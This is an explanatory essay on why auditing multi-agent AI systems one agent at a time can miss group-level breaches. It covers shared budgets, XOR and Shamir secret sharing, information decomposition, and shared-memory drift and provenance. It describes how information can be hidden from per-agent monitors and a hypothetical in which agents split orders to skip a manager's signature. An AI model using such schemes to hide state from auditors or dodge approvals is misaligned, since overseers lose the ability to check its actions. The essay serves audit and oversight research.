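# Group-level state in multi-agent AI systems and the limits of auditing agents one at a time

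## Agents, their state, and what a per-agent audit reads

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. A program gives the model instructions and a task, carries out the actions the model's output calls for (a web search, an edit to a file, a payment), adds the results to the model's input and starts the next round. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses the term "multi-agent system" wherever two or more agents can affect what each other does or knows. The framework reports that few organisations consulted in mid-2026 connect agents on purpose, apart from using coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. Agents that serve different employees can still interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

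A group of agents can have group-level state, a condition that affects what the group does next but that nobody can read from any one agent's state. An auditor who examines the agents one at a time may therefore pass all of them while the group as a whole is breaking a rule.

Suppose a company runs four purchasing agents. Each may spend up to 4,000 euros, and the company's limit for all purchases is 10,000. On the same morning, each agent orders goods for 3,000 euros. An auditor checks each agent's record separately, finds 3,000 euros spent against a cap of 4,000, and passes all four. The company has now spent 12,000 euros. No agent had that figure in its context, no file contains it, and no program computed it. Even so, when the invoices fall due, the total empties the purchasing account, and further orders from all four agents fail.

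Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence*, a preprint from the company Tote AI, that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. For example, if the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a similar example, in which purchases of $45,000 and $60,000 are each permitted but together exceed a $100,000 budget. Database engineers have long called this failure write skew. It occurs when two transactions each check a rule against the same old data and their combined effect breaks the rule. In Sterling's terms, the budget limit is an invariant, a statement that must stay true of the global state, but each agent can check only its local state.

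### What carries state in an agent and around it

The weights are the numbers in a model that training sets. All agents that run on the same model have the same weights, and in an ordinary deployment these do not change while the agents work. They carry general knowledge and dispositions, but no record of recent instructions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, however, describes research systems that write experience into small add-on sets of weights during a task. Such memory is quick to use but very hard to audit, because nobody can look up an entry, trace it to a source, or delete it like a row in a database.

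An agent's instructions are text that sets its role, permissions and spending cap. They enter the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at one time, together with recent messages, tool results and whatever the surrounding program has fetched from memory. The context window empties when the session ends, and in a long session the program replaces older passages with a summary. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), such a summary can drop a constraint the user set. A purchasing agent could then go on working without its cap, although the full transcript of the session still contains it. To find out what the agent was acting on, an auditor needs the context as it stood at that moment, because the transcript alone may mislead.

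Many agents also have a private memory, a file or database of notes that lasts from one session to the next. The last part of an agent's state is its activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Most are discarded immediately, but the server keeps some in a cache between calls to avoid recomputing them. Shah and Kathrotia note that if the program cancels a step and deletes its text, the cache may still hold activations computed from that text. The visible text is then no longer the agent's entire state.

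The harness is the code around the model that assembles each prompt, executes tool calls and moves information between these stores. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep the active approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. They count the environment (files, web pages, running programs) among the stores that a single agent reads and writes. For a group, it is more useful to classify stores by which agents have access to them. A notebook is part of an agent's state if only that agent reads and writes it. If several agents use it, its contents are external state that belongs to none of them.

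Three parts of a deployment lie outside every agent in this sense: message channels, shared files and databases, and the orchestrating program. In the formal model of *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), sending a message adds it to the context of both sender and receiver, so both agents hold a copy. A chat server or message board may keep a third copy, which survives after both contexts have emptied. An entry that one agent writes to a shared file or database can direct another agent days later, without any exchange between the two. The orchestrating program starts the agents, hands out tasks, forwards messages, and perhaps counts votes or rounds. When it delegates a task, the new agent typically gets part of the available state and a context of its own.

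Some deployments use another language model as the orchestrator. This manager is also an agent with its own context, so Heng's limit applies to it too, and it can act only on the information it receives. A manager that never receives the order amounts can't protect the budget any better than the buyers can.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, sorts these connections by what they do. Messages spread influence from one agent to another, shared state preserves it, aggregation combines several agents' outputs into one result, and delegation passes on authority. The evidence an auditor needs is therefore scattered. Reid and colleagues list "distributed multi-agent state" as a separate risk factor because the reasoning behind a decision can be spread across several contexts and the handoffs between them, with no single record of the whole. Some of the evidence may also be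 outside the deployment. In the purchasing case, the suppliers now hold the orders, and for Ding and colleagues, somebody must be able to trace such external effects back to the internal records that led to them.

### Four examinations

An audit of such a deployment can take four forms, and they give different results in the purchasing case.

| Examination | What the auditor reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
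| Testing the model before deployment | Its answers to prepared prompts and tasks | The model keeps to a stated cap |
| Inspecting one running agent | That agent's instructions, transcript and memory, perhaps its activations | 3,000 of 4,000 spent: pass |
| Inspecting all agents, judging each separately | The same material for all four | Four passes |
| Judging all agents together | The four records, with the messages and files that connect them | 12,000 of 10,000 spent: fail |

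Model testing, inspecting one agent, and inspecting all agents separately are per-agent audits. An audit is joint only if it evaluates several agents together. Inspecting all four agents separately gives the auditor every number needed to find the breach, but it is still a per-agent audit because nobody adds the numbers up. In symbols, the separate inspection checks whether P(a₁), P(a₂), P(a₃) and P(a₄) all hold, where aᵢ is the state of agent i and P is a test for one agent. A joint audit checks whether Q(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, e) holds, where e is everything outside the agents.

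Per-agent audits are enough to check a rule about the group when that rule can be replaced with one rule per agent, such that any combination of agents that pass is acceptable. The company's limit of 10,000 failed because four caps of 4,000 permit a total of 16,000. If the caps had been 2,500, no combination of permitted orders could have exceeded the limit, and four separate audits would have been enough. Heng lists two fixes: quotas like these, which add up to the shared budget, and a central ledger that checks the total before each order takes effect. Quotas reduce flexibility because they forbid one agent to spend 7,000 while the others spend 1,000 each, even though the total stays within the company's limit.

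*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines what an agent can know, and the definition also fits auditors: two global states are indistinguishable to an agent if its local observation is the same in both, and the agent knows a fact only if the fact holds in every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one. The first buyer's record shows 3,000 euros. If the other three agents bought nothing, the company has spent 3,000; if they all went to their caps, it has spent 15,000. The record is the same in both cases, so an auditor reading it cannot tell whether the company is within its limit. The buyer is in the same position when it considers a further order of 500, which its own cap allows. It could refuse every order and so never break the rule, but it would then be what Heng describes as a "perfectly safe and perfectly useless" validator.

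Reading a few agents' records together may also miss a breach. Any two of the four purchasing records add up to 6,000 and any three to 9,000, both within the limit, so the breach appears only when all four are read together. Heng proves that no fixed subgroup size is safe in general, because for every number k there are sets of requirements in which any k can hold together but the whole set cannot. The smallest example has three variables and requires that A equal B, B equal C, and A differ from C. However, if the overlaps between agents form a tree, as in a chain from planner to programmer to tester, requirements that agree pair by pair also agree as a whole. This result covers only what neighbouring agents share, so it does not protect a budget that appears in no agent's view.

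*Pandora's Toolbox* states as a theorem that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even if each of its agents is safe. The paper constructs two agents that are each safe on every input but form an unsafe pair. It also notes that a whole system can be treated as one larger agent, so its results on single agents apply to systems too. A joint audit therefore covers the interactions that per-agent audits miss, but it is still subject to whatever difficulties there are in judging a single agent.

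Reid and colleagues conclude that an organisation should test the whole system as well as its components, with all agents in their intended configuration and over many rounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if every agent has passed its own evaluation. Such tests examine the agents jointly and can show how the group tends to behave, but they cannot include the files and messages that the real deployment will accumulate later.

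*SoK* warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that every failure in a multi-agent setting depends on interaction. Suppose one purchasing agent had spent 9,000 euros and the other three 1,000 each. The total would again be 12,000, but one agent would have exceeded its cap, and an ordinary inspection of that agent would have found the cause. In the original case, no agent exceeded its cap, and the order that took the total past 10,000 did so only because of when it arrived. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions and that an investigator can attribute only to the participants together.

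### Where group-level state may sit

The simplest place for group-level state is outside the agents. If the orchestrating program had kept a running total in a spreadsheet and stopped all orders at some threshold, the total would have been external state. An auditor could have found it by opening the spreadsheet, but not by reading all four agents.

In the case as described, the total is divided among the agents, and each holds a readable part of it, its own 3,000 euros. From the first record alone, an auditor learns that the company has spent at least 3,000 euros and, if all the agents kept to their caps, at most 15,000. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites research on hidden profiles in human groups, in which the members together have the decisive information but fail to combine it. It argues that a system of agents can fail the same way, because information that the system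 jointly contains never becomes jointly accessible.

Information can also exist only in the combination of the agents' states, so that no single agent's state reveals any of it. For example, two agents might each hold a random four-digit number, chosen so that the last four digits of their sum are the code to a safe. Either number alone is compatible with every possible code, so an auditor who reads only one learns nothing about the code. This is an extreme case of synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone.

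Let s be the complete state of the deployment and F the rule that turns it into the next state. The spreadsheet, the four amounts and the two random numbers are all parts of s, but a tendency that appears once agents interact belongs to F. Suppose each purchasing agent has the instruction to order early when a supplier's stock runs low. A single agent places one order and stops. When four agents use the same supplier, each order lowers the stock that the other three find, which sets off more orders. Together the agents tend to buy up the stock, although none of them has an instruction to empty the warehouse.

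The phrase "no single agent stores it" therefore fits these cases to different degrees. It fits the safe code most strictly, since no agent stores the code or any readable part of it. It is also literally true of the spreadsheet total, but the spreadsheet stores that total where anyone with access can find it. When state is divided, no single agent stores the whole, though individual agents do store the parts. The phrase fits a tendency only loosely, because nothing stores a tendency as an item of information, and its causes may be visible in each agent's instructions. If the four buyers are copies of one another, a tester with a single copy and a description of how the copies connect could run the group and watch the tendency appear.

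The classification also holds only for a given moment. Once a purchasing agent opens the spreadsheet, the total is in its context, and an audit of that agent alone would find it. Similarly, once one of the two agents with random numbers sends its number to the other, the receiver has everything needed to open the safe. A per-agent audit could then succeed, though it could not have before the number was sent.

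## How a group can hold information that each member lacks

The safe code that two agents hold as two random numbers can shrink to a single bit, and the proof that neither agent knows it then fits into a table of four rows. Let S be the secret, a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One agent holds X₁, another fair bit that has nothing to do with S. The other agent holds X₂ = S XOR X₁. XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Four cases are possible, all equally likely:

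| S (secret) | X₁ (first agent) | X₂ (second agent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An auditor who reads only X₁ = 0 can rule out the second and fourth rows. S is 0 in one of the remaining rows and 1 in the other, so the auditor knows no more about S than before. Reading only X₂ = 0 leaves the first and fourth rows, again with one 0 and one 1. The second agent calculated X₂ from the secret, but because the calculation also used the random X₁, X₂ alone reveals nothing about S. An auditor who reads both bits has only one row left and knows S.

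Mutual information expresses this as a number. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explain it through surprise, which for an outcome of probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, and an outcome that was certain has none. The mutual information I(S;X) is the average amount by which knowing X lowers the surprise of S:

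I(S;X) = Σ p(s,x) · [log₂ 1/p(s) − log₂ 1/p(s|x)]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and p(s|x) is the probability of s for someone who knows x. Either value of S has a surprise of 1 bit for someone who has read nothing. The surprise is the same for someone who knows only X₁, because either value still has probability 1/2, so I(S;X₁) = 1 − 1 = 0. Likewise, I(S;X₂) = 0. For someone who knows both bits, the actual value of S has probability 1 and a surprise of 0 bits, so I(S;X₁,X₂) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

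Mutual information is zero only if two variables are entirely independent, whereas a correlation of zero can hide a nonlinear relation (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*). Because the mutual information between X₁ and S is zero, no analysis of X₁ alone can predict S correctly more than half the time.

The result depends on how the agents got their bits. If X₁ is 1 nine times out of ten, an auditor who reads only X₂ can guess that S is the opposite bit and be right just as often; I(S;X₂) rises to 0.53 bits. The agents also need a fresh X₁ for every secret. If they reuse it for a second secret T, the second agent holds S XOR X₁ and T XOR X₁, which are equal exactly when S and T are equal. The proof establishes that a group can hold a secret this way, but it is not evidence that groups of language-model agents do. A group that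 tried would need a good source of random numbers and some care in using it.

### More than two holders

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. For example, a dealer can share the secret 7 among three agents so that any two can recover it. The dealer works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 10, say 3, and calculates points on the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The first agent gets f(1) = 10, the second gets f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and the third gets f(3) = 16, which is 5. The dealer gives nobody f(0), which is the secret.

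Any two agents can recover the secret by working backwards. The first and second subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third find the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and two steps back from 2 give 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The first and third shares are two steps apart and differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 7.

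One agent alone learns nothing about the secret. The first agent knows that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. A secret of 0 would go with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to a secret of 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope. If all eleven secrets were equally likely beforehand, they still are. This works only because the agents receive remainders. In ordinary arithmetic the second agent would hold 13, the sum of the secret and twice the slope, and could conclude that the secret is odd.

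For a higher threshold k, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial that has k − 1 random coefficients. The textbook *Joy of Cryptography* gives the example of a key split into seven pieces, of which any five recover the key and any four reveal nothing. An auditor who reads the records of four holders together therefore learns nothing about the key, while adding a fifth record reveals all of it. This is an extreme case of Heng's result that no fixed subgroup size is safe.

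Cutting a code in half, by contrast, gives each agent some of the information. Suppose the code is 4071 and one agent holds 40 while another holds 71. Neither has the whole code, but an auditor who reads the first agent's record can cut the candidates from 10,000 to 100. The whole code contains about 13.3 bits of information, and each half provides about 6.6. As with the purchasing agents' amounts, an auditor who finds one part learns something and may look for the rest.

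### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Williams and Beer proposed a method, partial information decomposition, for separating such cases. It splits the information that several sources give about a target Y. With two sources there are four parts. Redundant information R is available from either source alone, unique information (U₁ or U₂) from one source only, and synergistic information Syn only from the two together. Mutual information supplies three equations:

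I(Y;X₁) = R + U₁

I(Y;X₂) = R + U₂

I(Y;X₁,X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + Syn

Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that these three equations have four unknowns, so an analyst needs a further rule that fixes one of the parts. The XOR example doesn't need this rule as long as no part can be negative. The first two equations have 0 on the left, so R, U₁ and U₂ must all be 0, and the whole bit is synergy.

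The extra rule usually matters. Suppose two buyers each independently place either an order for 6,000 euros or no order, with equal probability, and the company's limit is 10,000. Let Y be 1 if the company exceeds its limit, which happens only if both buyers order (a relation engineers call an AND gate). A breach has probability 1/4 and a surprise of 2 bits, while no breach has probability 3/4 and a surprise of 0.415 bits. The average surprise, or entropy, is ¼ · 2 + ¾ · 0.415 = 0.811 bits. Both records together show whether a breach occurred, so they provide all 0.811 bits. If an auditor reads only the first record and finds no order, a breach is impossible and no surprise remains. If the auditor finds an order, a breach has probability 1/2 and 1 bit remains. The two cases are equally likely, so 0.5 bits remain on average, and one record provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

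A common way to fix the fourth unknown is the minimum-mutual-information rule, which sets the redundancy R equal to the smaller of I(Y;X₁) and I(Y;X₂). Both are 0.311 bits here, so R is 0.311 bits, neither record has unique information, and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

Griffith and Koch (2011), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, get a different answer for the same gate. They argue that two independent sources cannot have redundant information, because neither provides any information about the other. With R = 0, each source has 0.311 bits of unique information, and only 0.189 bits are left for synergy. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, argue that even independent sources can have redundant information, because of the rule that links them to the target. They call this mechanistic redundancy. For example, a record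 without an order leads to the conclusion "no breach" whichever buyer it belongs to. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) supports them with a calculation that varies the correlation between the inputs. When the inputs are identical, the redundancy of the AND gate is 1 bit. It falls as they become less alike, but is still about 0.311 bits when they are independent.

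Harder and colleagues also found a case in which Williams and Beer's original measure gives the wrong answer, and Liardi and colleagues report that the minimum rule has the same weakness. In this case, the sources are two independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, but about a different half of it. The minimum rule compares only the amounts, so it counts 1 bit as shared. The third equation then gives another bit of synergy, even though each half of the target can be read from one source.

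| Rule | AND gate: redundant / unique to each / synergy | Copy of two independent bits: redundant / unique to each / synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum mutual information | 0.311 / 0 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Griffith and Koch | 0 / 0.311 / 0.189 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Harder and colleagues | 0.311 / 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 / 0 |

The last column is more worrying for an audit. For the code cut in half, the minimum rule counts 6.6 of the 13.3 bits as synergy, so a positive synergy figure under this rule does not prove that individual records would have been useless.

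Harder and colleagues proposed an extra requirement, the identity axiom, to exclude such results: if a target merely copies its two sources, the redundancy must equal the mutual information between them. But Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that with three sources, no measure can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's original ones while keeping every part non-negative. Their counterexample again uses XOR. The sources are two independent bits and their XOR, and the target is all three. The target has only 2 bits of entropy, because any two of its bits determine the third. Yet each bit is available both from its own source and from the other two sources together, and the axioms require a separate 1-bit part for each of these three overlaps. Those parts total 3 bits, but all the parts must sum to 2, so some other part must be −1.

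Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on the best one. The number of parts grows quickly with the number of sources. Three sources give 18, and Riedl and Rosas call the full calculation intractable for six or more. Some of the additional parts mix redundancy with synergy. Shamir's three-agent example falls under one of these, since each pair of agents provides the secret synergistically and the three pairs provide it redundantly. If an auditor erases one agent's share, the other two can therefore still recover the secret, whereas erasing either bit in the two-agent example makes S unrecoverable.

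This dispute does not affect the possibility proof, which uses only mutual information. It also does not affect the most useful number in the purchasing example, the average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty that an auditor still has about a breach after reading one record.

### What the group would know if its members pooled

Computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses described a similar situation among the processors in a network long before anyone built agents from language models. They defined distributed knowledge as what a group would know if its members pooled everything they know. This extends the single-agent definition in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* to a group by counting only the states that no member can rule out.

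Suppose the two agents hold X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, so that S = 1. The first agent cannot distinguish this state from (1, 1), and the second cannot distinguish it from (0, 0). S is 0 in both of those states, so neither agent knows S. But the second agent can rule out (1, 1), the first can rule out (0, 0), and both can rule out (0, 1). Only the actual state remains, so the group has distributed knowledge that S = 1.

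Distributed knowledge is a much wider notion than synergy. The holders of the two halves of a code have distributed knowledge of the code, and so do two agents who both know all of it. The definition also covers only certainties. If an auditor finds one order for 6,000 euros and raises the probability of a breach from 1/4 to 1/2, mutual information includes that change but distributed knowledge does not. Distributed knowledge also doesn't imply that anybody will pool the information. The four purchasing agents had distributed knowledge that the company had spent 12,000 euros, but that did not stop them.

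### Objections

The XOR example contains nothing beyond two bits and the rule that connects them. A sceptic may therefore say that group-level state is only a way of talking about the agents and their relations, and that a complete inspection would recover all of it. The sceptic is right about the inspection. In *Synergy as the failure of distributivity*, Sevostianov and Feinerman (2024) analyse the same four-row table and conclude that the synergistic bit is not new to the system. X₁ and X₂ together have 2 bits of entropy, and S is one of those bits, even though it seems to come out of nowhere when somebody combines the sources. The proof does not depend on whether such a group is also an agent in its own right.

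"Complete", however, means more than having all the agents' records. The auditor must also know the rule that relates the bits to S. If the agents are equally likely to be using XOR or its opposite, an auditor who has both bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing S. The rule may be in the agents' instructions, where the auditor can read it, or in a program or device that the auditor has never seen. The auditor must also know which agents' bits belong together, and twenty agents can form 1,048,555 different groups of two or more. Past uses of the secret would narrow the search quickly, but an auditor who arrives before the first use has none to examine.

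Another reply is that S, though invisible in each agent, must become visible somewhere before it can do any harm. This is correct for any single action by a single agent, because whatever an agent calculates from X₁ alone is as independent of S as X₁ is. If an action depends on S, whatever produced it must have received input from both agents, and an auditor can monitor that component. In the example of the safe, the agent that enters the code has it in its context at that moment. If a deployment has few components that combine input from different agents, monitoring them may well take less work than reading every agent's memory.

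The junction does not have to be an agent. A staircase lamp, for example, may have a switch on each floor. With the usual wiring, flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off, so the position of one switch does not show whether the lamp is on. The wiring combines the two positions, and neither switch holds the result. Similarly, the purchasing total took effect in the company's account without any agent adding it up. An auditor could have watched the account, but that would go beyond auditing the agents one at a time.

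A group can even calculate with a secret before anyone reconstructs it. Suppose the three agents with the shares 10, 2 and 5 of the secret 7 receive a second set of shares, 7, 1 and 6, which encode the secret 2 with a slope of 5. Each agent adds its own two shares modulo 11, which gives 6, 3 and 0. These are valid shares of 9, the sum of the two secrets. The agents have updated a total without exchanging a message, and none of them knows the old total or the new one. Someone still has to combine two shares before the group can act on the total, but many updates may have happened by then, and an auditor who watches only that last step sees only the latest total.

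Another concern is that synergy depends on how the observer divides up the system. If an observer treats the two agents as a single source, that source provides the whole bit and there is no synergy. Synergy also depends on the choice of target. An example from Williams and Beer can be applied to an approval that is equally likely to be with a first agent, a second agent or neither. Each agent's record shows only whether that agent has it. When the target is the approval's location, their measure finds 0.585 bits of redundancy, a third of a bit unique to each record, and a third of a bit of synergy. If the target is instead the first agent's record, and the sources are the approval's location and the second agent's record, the location alone determines the target and there is no synergy, although the system itself has not changed. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not specify the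 parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure, and that any claim of synergy is relative to those choices.

In an audit, other people have already made most of these choices. The parts are the records that the auditor judges separately, and the target is the fact that the rule is about. Once both are fixed, whether one record provides information about the target no longer depends on the observer. The worry still applies to a target that somebody picks afterwards. If two agents hold unrelated random bits in memory, for example in their session numbers, neither agent holds the XOR of those bits. The XOR is a fact about the pair, but it doesn't matter if nothing in the deployment depends on it. An auditor who claims to have found group-level state must therefore show both the synergy and its effect on the group.

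### Which audits the proof limits

The proof applies to any attempt to determine S from one agent, whether by reading a transcript, searching a memory or running a probe (a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations). In this case, X₁ must stand for the agent's complete state, including its instructions and activations. If that state is independent of S, a better tool cannot help. With a secret-sharing scheme, the same limit applies to any group of holders smaller than the threshold, even if the auditor examines them together.

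Inspecting both agents does not solve this problem if the audit judges each one separately, on its own record. Suppose a company's rule requires S = 0, so the only compliant combinations of (X₁, X₂) are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Such an audit has a list of acceptable values for each agent and passes the group if both values are on their lists. If the audit passes both compliant combinations, each list must contain 0 and 1, so it also passes (0, 1) and (1, 0), which break the rule. If the audit excludes every violation, its lists can allow at most one combination, so it rejects at least one of the two compliant combinations.

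This limit does not apply to joint audits, even if the auditor copies the two bits on different days before taking their XOR. It also does not apply to tests of the group's behavior over time, which use the agents' outputs together, or to an audit of a single agent that has already received the other's bit.

Despite the proof, auditing a single agent can reveal that a scheme exists. If an agent has been told to keep a number and reveal it only to a certain colleague, an auditor can read that instruction, even though the agent's state may be independent of S and so not reveal its value. If the rule forbids hidden codes altogether, one such instruction is enough to fail the agent without a second record.

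## Persistent memory stored outside the agents

Agents can store information outside any one of them by leaving a note in a shared file, without using secret sharing. Biologists use the term stigmergy for coordination through traces left in the environment. Ants, for example, leave pheromone on the ground, and other ants follow the trail without meeting the ones that laid it. A shared memory store for language-model agents works similarly, except that the traces are text, and software may rewrite or discard them before they are read.

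### One note, from its writer to a successor

Suppose the purchasing company also requires a manager's signature on any order above 2,000 euros. In March, agent A needs 3,000 euros' worth of goods from a supplier called Lindner. The manager signs, and asks for two invoices of 1,500 euros each because the warehouse can take only half the goods at a time. Agent A places the order and writes in the shared store: "Lindner, 3,000 euros, signed by manager. Two invoices this time, warehouse half full." An audit of agent A finds a signed order and an accurate note.

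The note may not get into the store. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents. (Some of them work for the company behind it.) In one test, they wrote pairs of contradictory facts, and the service rejected 206 of 400 writes as duplicates. This was partly because the test texts were so alike, but real corrections are often close to the original too, since they may change only one word. In all 90 cases where the service accepted both facts, it marked the older one as outdated. Agent A's transcript therefore shows what agent A tried to write, but an auditor has to open the store to see what it contains.

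Suppose the store accepts the note. Overnight, a program uses a language model to shorten the entries, and the note becomes "Lindner: split large orders into two invoices." The new version omits the signature, the reason and the words "this time." An auditor who checks agent A will still find the original wording, and one who checks the other buyers will find nothing, because none of them has read the new entry.

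Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, measured such changes in memories that language models wrote from long conversations. They followed the memories through repeated rewriting and counted those that misstated an event's timing or its status (planned, uncertain or done). With the model Gemma as the writer, the share with the wrong timing rose from 8.4% after the first extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round, and the share with the wrong status rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen, both rates passed 90%. These figures show a trend but do not isolate its cause, because the writer's settings and the set of memories also varied between rounds.

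In May, agent B needs goods for 3,200 euros from Lindner. It searches the store, finds the shortened entry and places two orders of 1,600 euros, neither of which needs a signature. The entry had no effect on the group until agent B read it; Ding and colleagues use the term "inert" for state that no agent ever reads. An audit of agent B now reveals the practice, since the entry is in the agent's context window. But agent B has a good excuse, because it followed what looked like company guidance. Nothing in its record shows that a manager had signed the original order.

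Agent B adds an entry: "Lindner: two orders of 1,600, no signature needed." The company then shuts down agent A, the only agent whose record contained the manager's condition, and deletes its context and private memory. In June, agent C starts work with an empty private memory, finds both entries and splits its order too. An audit of agent C shows that it relied on two entries that agree, but both go back to the same order in March.

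### Checking an entry against its history

An auditor could compare the shortened entry with the earlier conversations and transcripts, if the company still has them. Liu and Zhao tested how well this works on 400 unedited memories, 200 from each of two collections of long conversations. The memories came from conversations with users, so the study is only indirect evidence about a store that agents share.

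Liu and Zhao had language models judge every memory twice, first against the passages its writer had cited, and then with up to 12 more passages that a keyword search found in the earlier history. A memory passed only if the evidence supported its full meaning. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the job, and the causal link. Two model instances labelled each memory independently, and a further check settled disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

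In the first collection, the cited passages were insufficient for 85 of 200 memories. The wider search found support for 51 of those, leaving 34, or 17% of the collection, unsupported. In the second, it found support for 61 of 102, leaving 41, or about 21% of the collection. The study's headline figures of nearly 60% and 17 to 21% have different denominators. The first is the share of initially unsupported memories for which the wider search found support, and the second is the share of all memories that remained unsupported. Some of the remaining memories may have support that the keyword search missed.

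Even among the 201 memories that passed on their citations alone, 39 needed several passages together to support them. A checker that compares a memory with one passage at a time would wrongly reject these. But a checker that sees many passages at once can wrongly accept a false memory, a problem Liu and Zhao call the distributed-evidence paradox. A language model tends to accept a false memory when its pieces are each true and scattered through the history, even though nothing there connects them.

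Liu and Zhao isolated this effect with 70 sets of constructed examples. When the true pieces were spread over several passages, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the false memories by judging them as a whole, and 11.4% when it was also given a list of the claims to check. They then replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length. Acceptance of the false memories fell from 65–88%, depending on the method, to 10% or less, so the length of the text was not the main problem.

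The same weakness appeared with the natural memories. The three models tested accepted between 59% and about 90% of the unsupported ones, and two of the models accepted more when they saw the wider history. More detailed checking can also lead a model to reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao gave Gemma four additional true claims to verify alongside a valid memory, its acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

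Such a checker could fail on a case like the Lindner entry. The March history accurately records a large order, two invoices and a manager's consent, but none of these supports a general practice of splitting orders.

### Provenance records

To compare an entry with its history, the auditor must first know which history it came from. Margalit and colleagues use the term "provenance collapse" for a store whose readers can no longer trace entries to their origin. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, describe a shared memory designed to prevent this. Each entry has seven fields, m = (id, c, o, v, d, ℓ, η), and the shortened Lindner note might have these values:

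| Field | Meaning | Lindner entry |
|---|---|---|
| id | Identifier | M2 |
| c | Content | "Lindner: split large orders into two invoices" |
| o | Agent that owns the entry | Agent A |
| v | Visibility | All purchasing agents |
| d | Sources and parent entries | M1, agent A's original note |
| ℓ | Trust label, if any | None |
| η | Other metadata | Date, task |

The content field cannot replace the others. Suppose a second entry has the same words but comes from an email in which Lindner's salesman suggested keeping invoices below the signature limit. A check that reads only the content will treat the two entries alike, although one comes from an approved order and the other from an outsider with an interest in the result. The content also does not show whether the source was confidential or whether somebody has since withdrawn permission to use it.

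These fields help only if a source's restrictions pass to any entry that agents derive from it. In MAP-Graph, an agent may read a derived entry only if it is allowed to read every source that has recorded access limits. For example, if agents A and B may read one source, and agents A and C may read another, only agent A may read a summary of both.

An entry's trust score also depends on its ancestry and is the product of several factors. If an entry comes from a source with trust 0.8 and has been summarised once, that 0.8 is multiplied by 0.87 for the summary and by 0.95 for the default reliability of the writing agent, which gives 0.66. That is enough for an ordinary action, which requires 0.60, but not for a high-risk one, which requires 0.85. If the source is known to be poisoned (planted by an attacker), a further factor of 0.25 reduces the score to 0.17, which is too low even for answering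 a question. The constants are design choices, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that they measure how likely an entry is to be true.

Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks. They compared it with a version that checked each entry's own fields but not its ancestry. That version allowed 43.08% of the unauthorised reads that agents attempted and, in the tasks with poisoned memories, 36.44% of the actions it should have stopped. MAP-Graph allowed none of these reads or actions. Checking memory entries one at a time therefore has the same weakness as auditing agents individually.

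When Wang and colleagues removed MAP-Graph's permission filter, task success rose from 94.96% to 96.00%, but every attempted unauthorised read succeeded. A company that monitored only task success would have taken this for an improvement. The study is limited because each method ran only once and the tasks came with correct labels for trust and permissions. The store was also empty at the start of every task, so no entry outlived the agent that wrote it.

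Margalit and colleagues tested provenance on a live service. Their program wrote 50 chains of four entries, such as an observation, a hypothesis, a remedy and a check, and linked each entry to the one before it. Starting from the last entry, they recovered every chain with the correct writers, at a median of about 0.3 seconds per step. The test program supplied the links, so the result shows that the service preserves provenance, but agents might still omit links or record the wrong ones.

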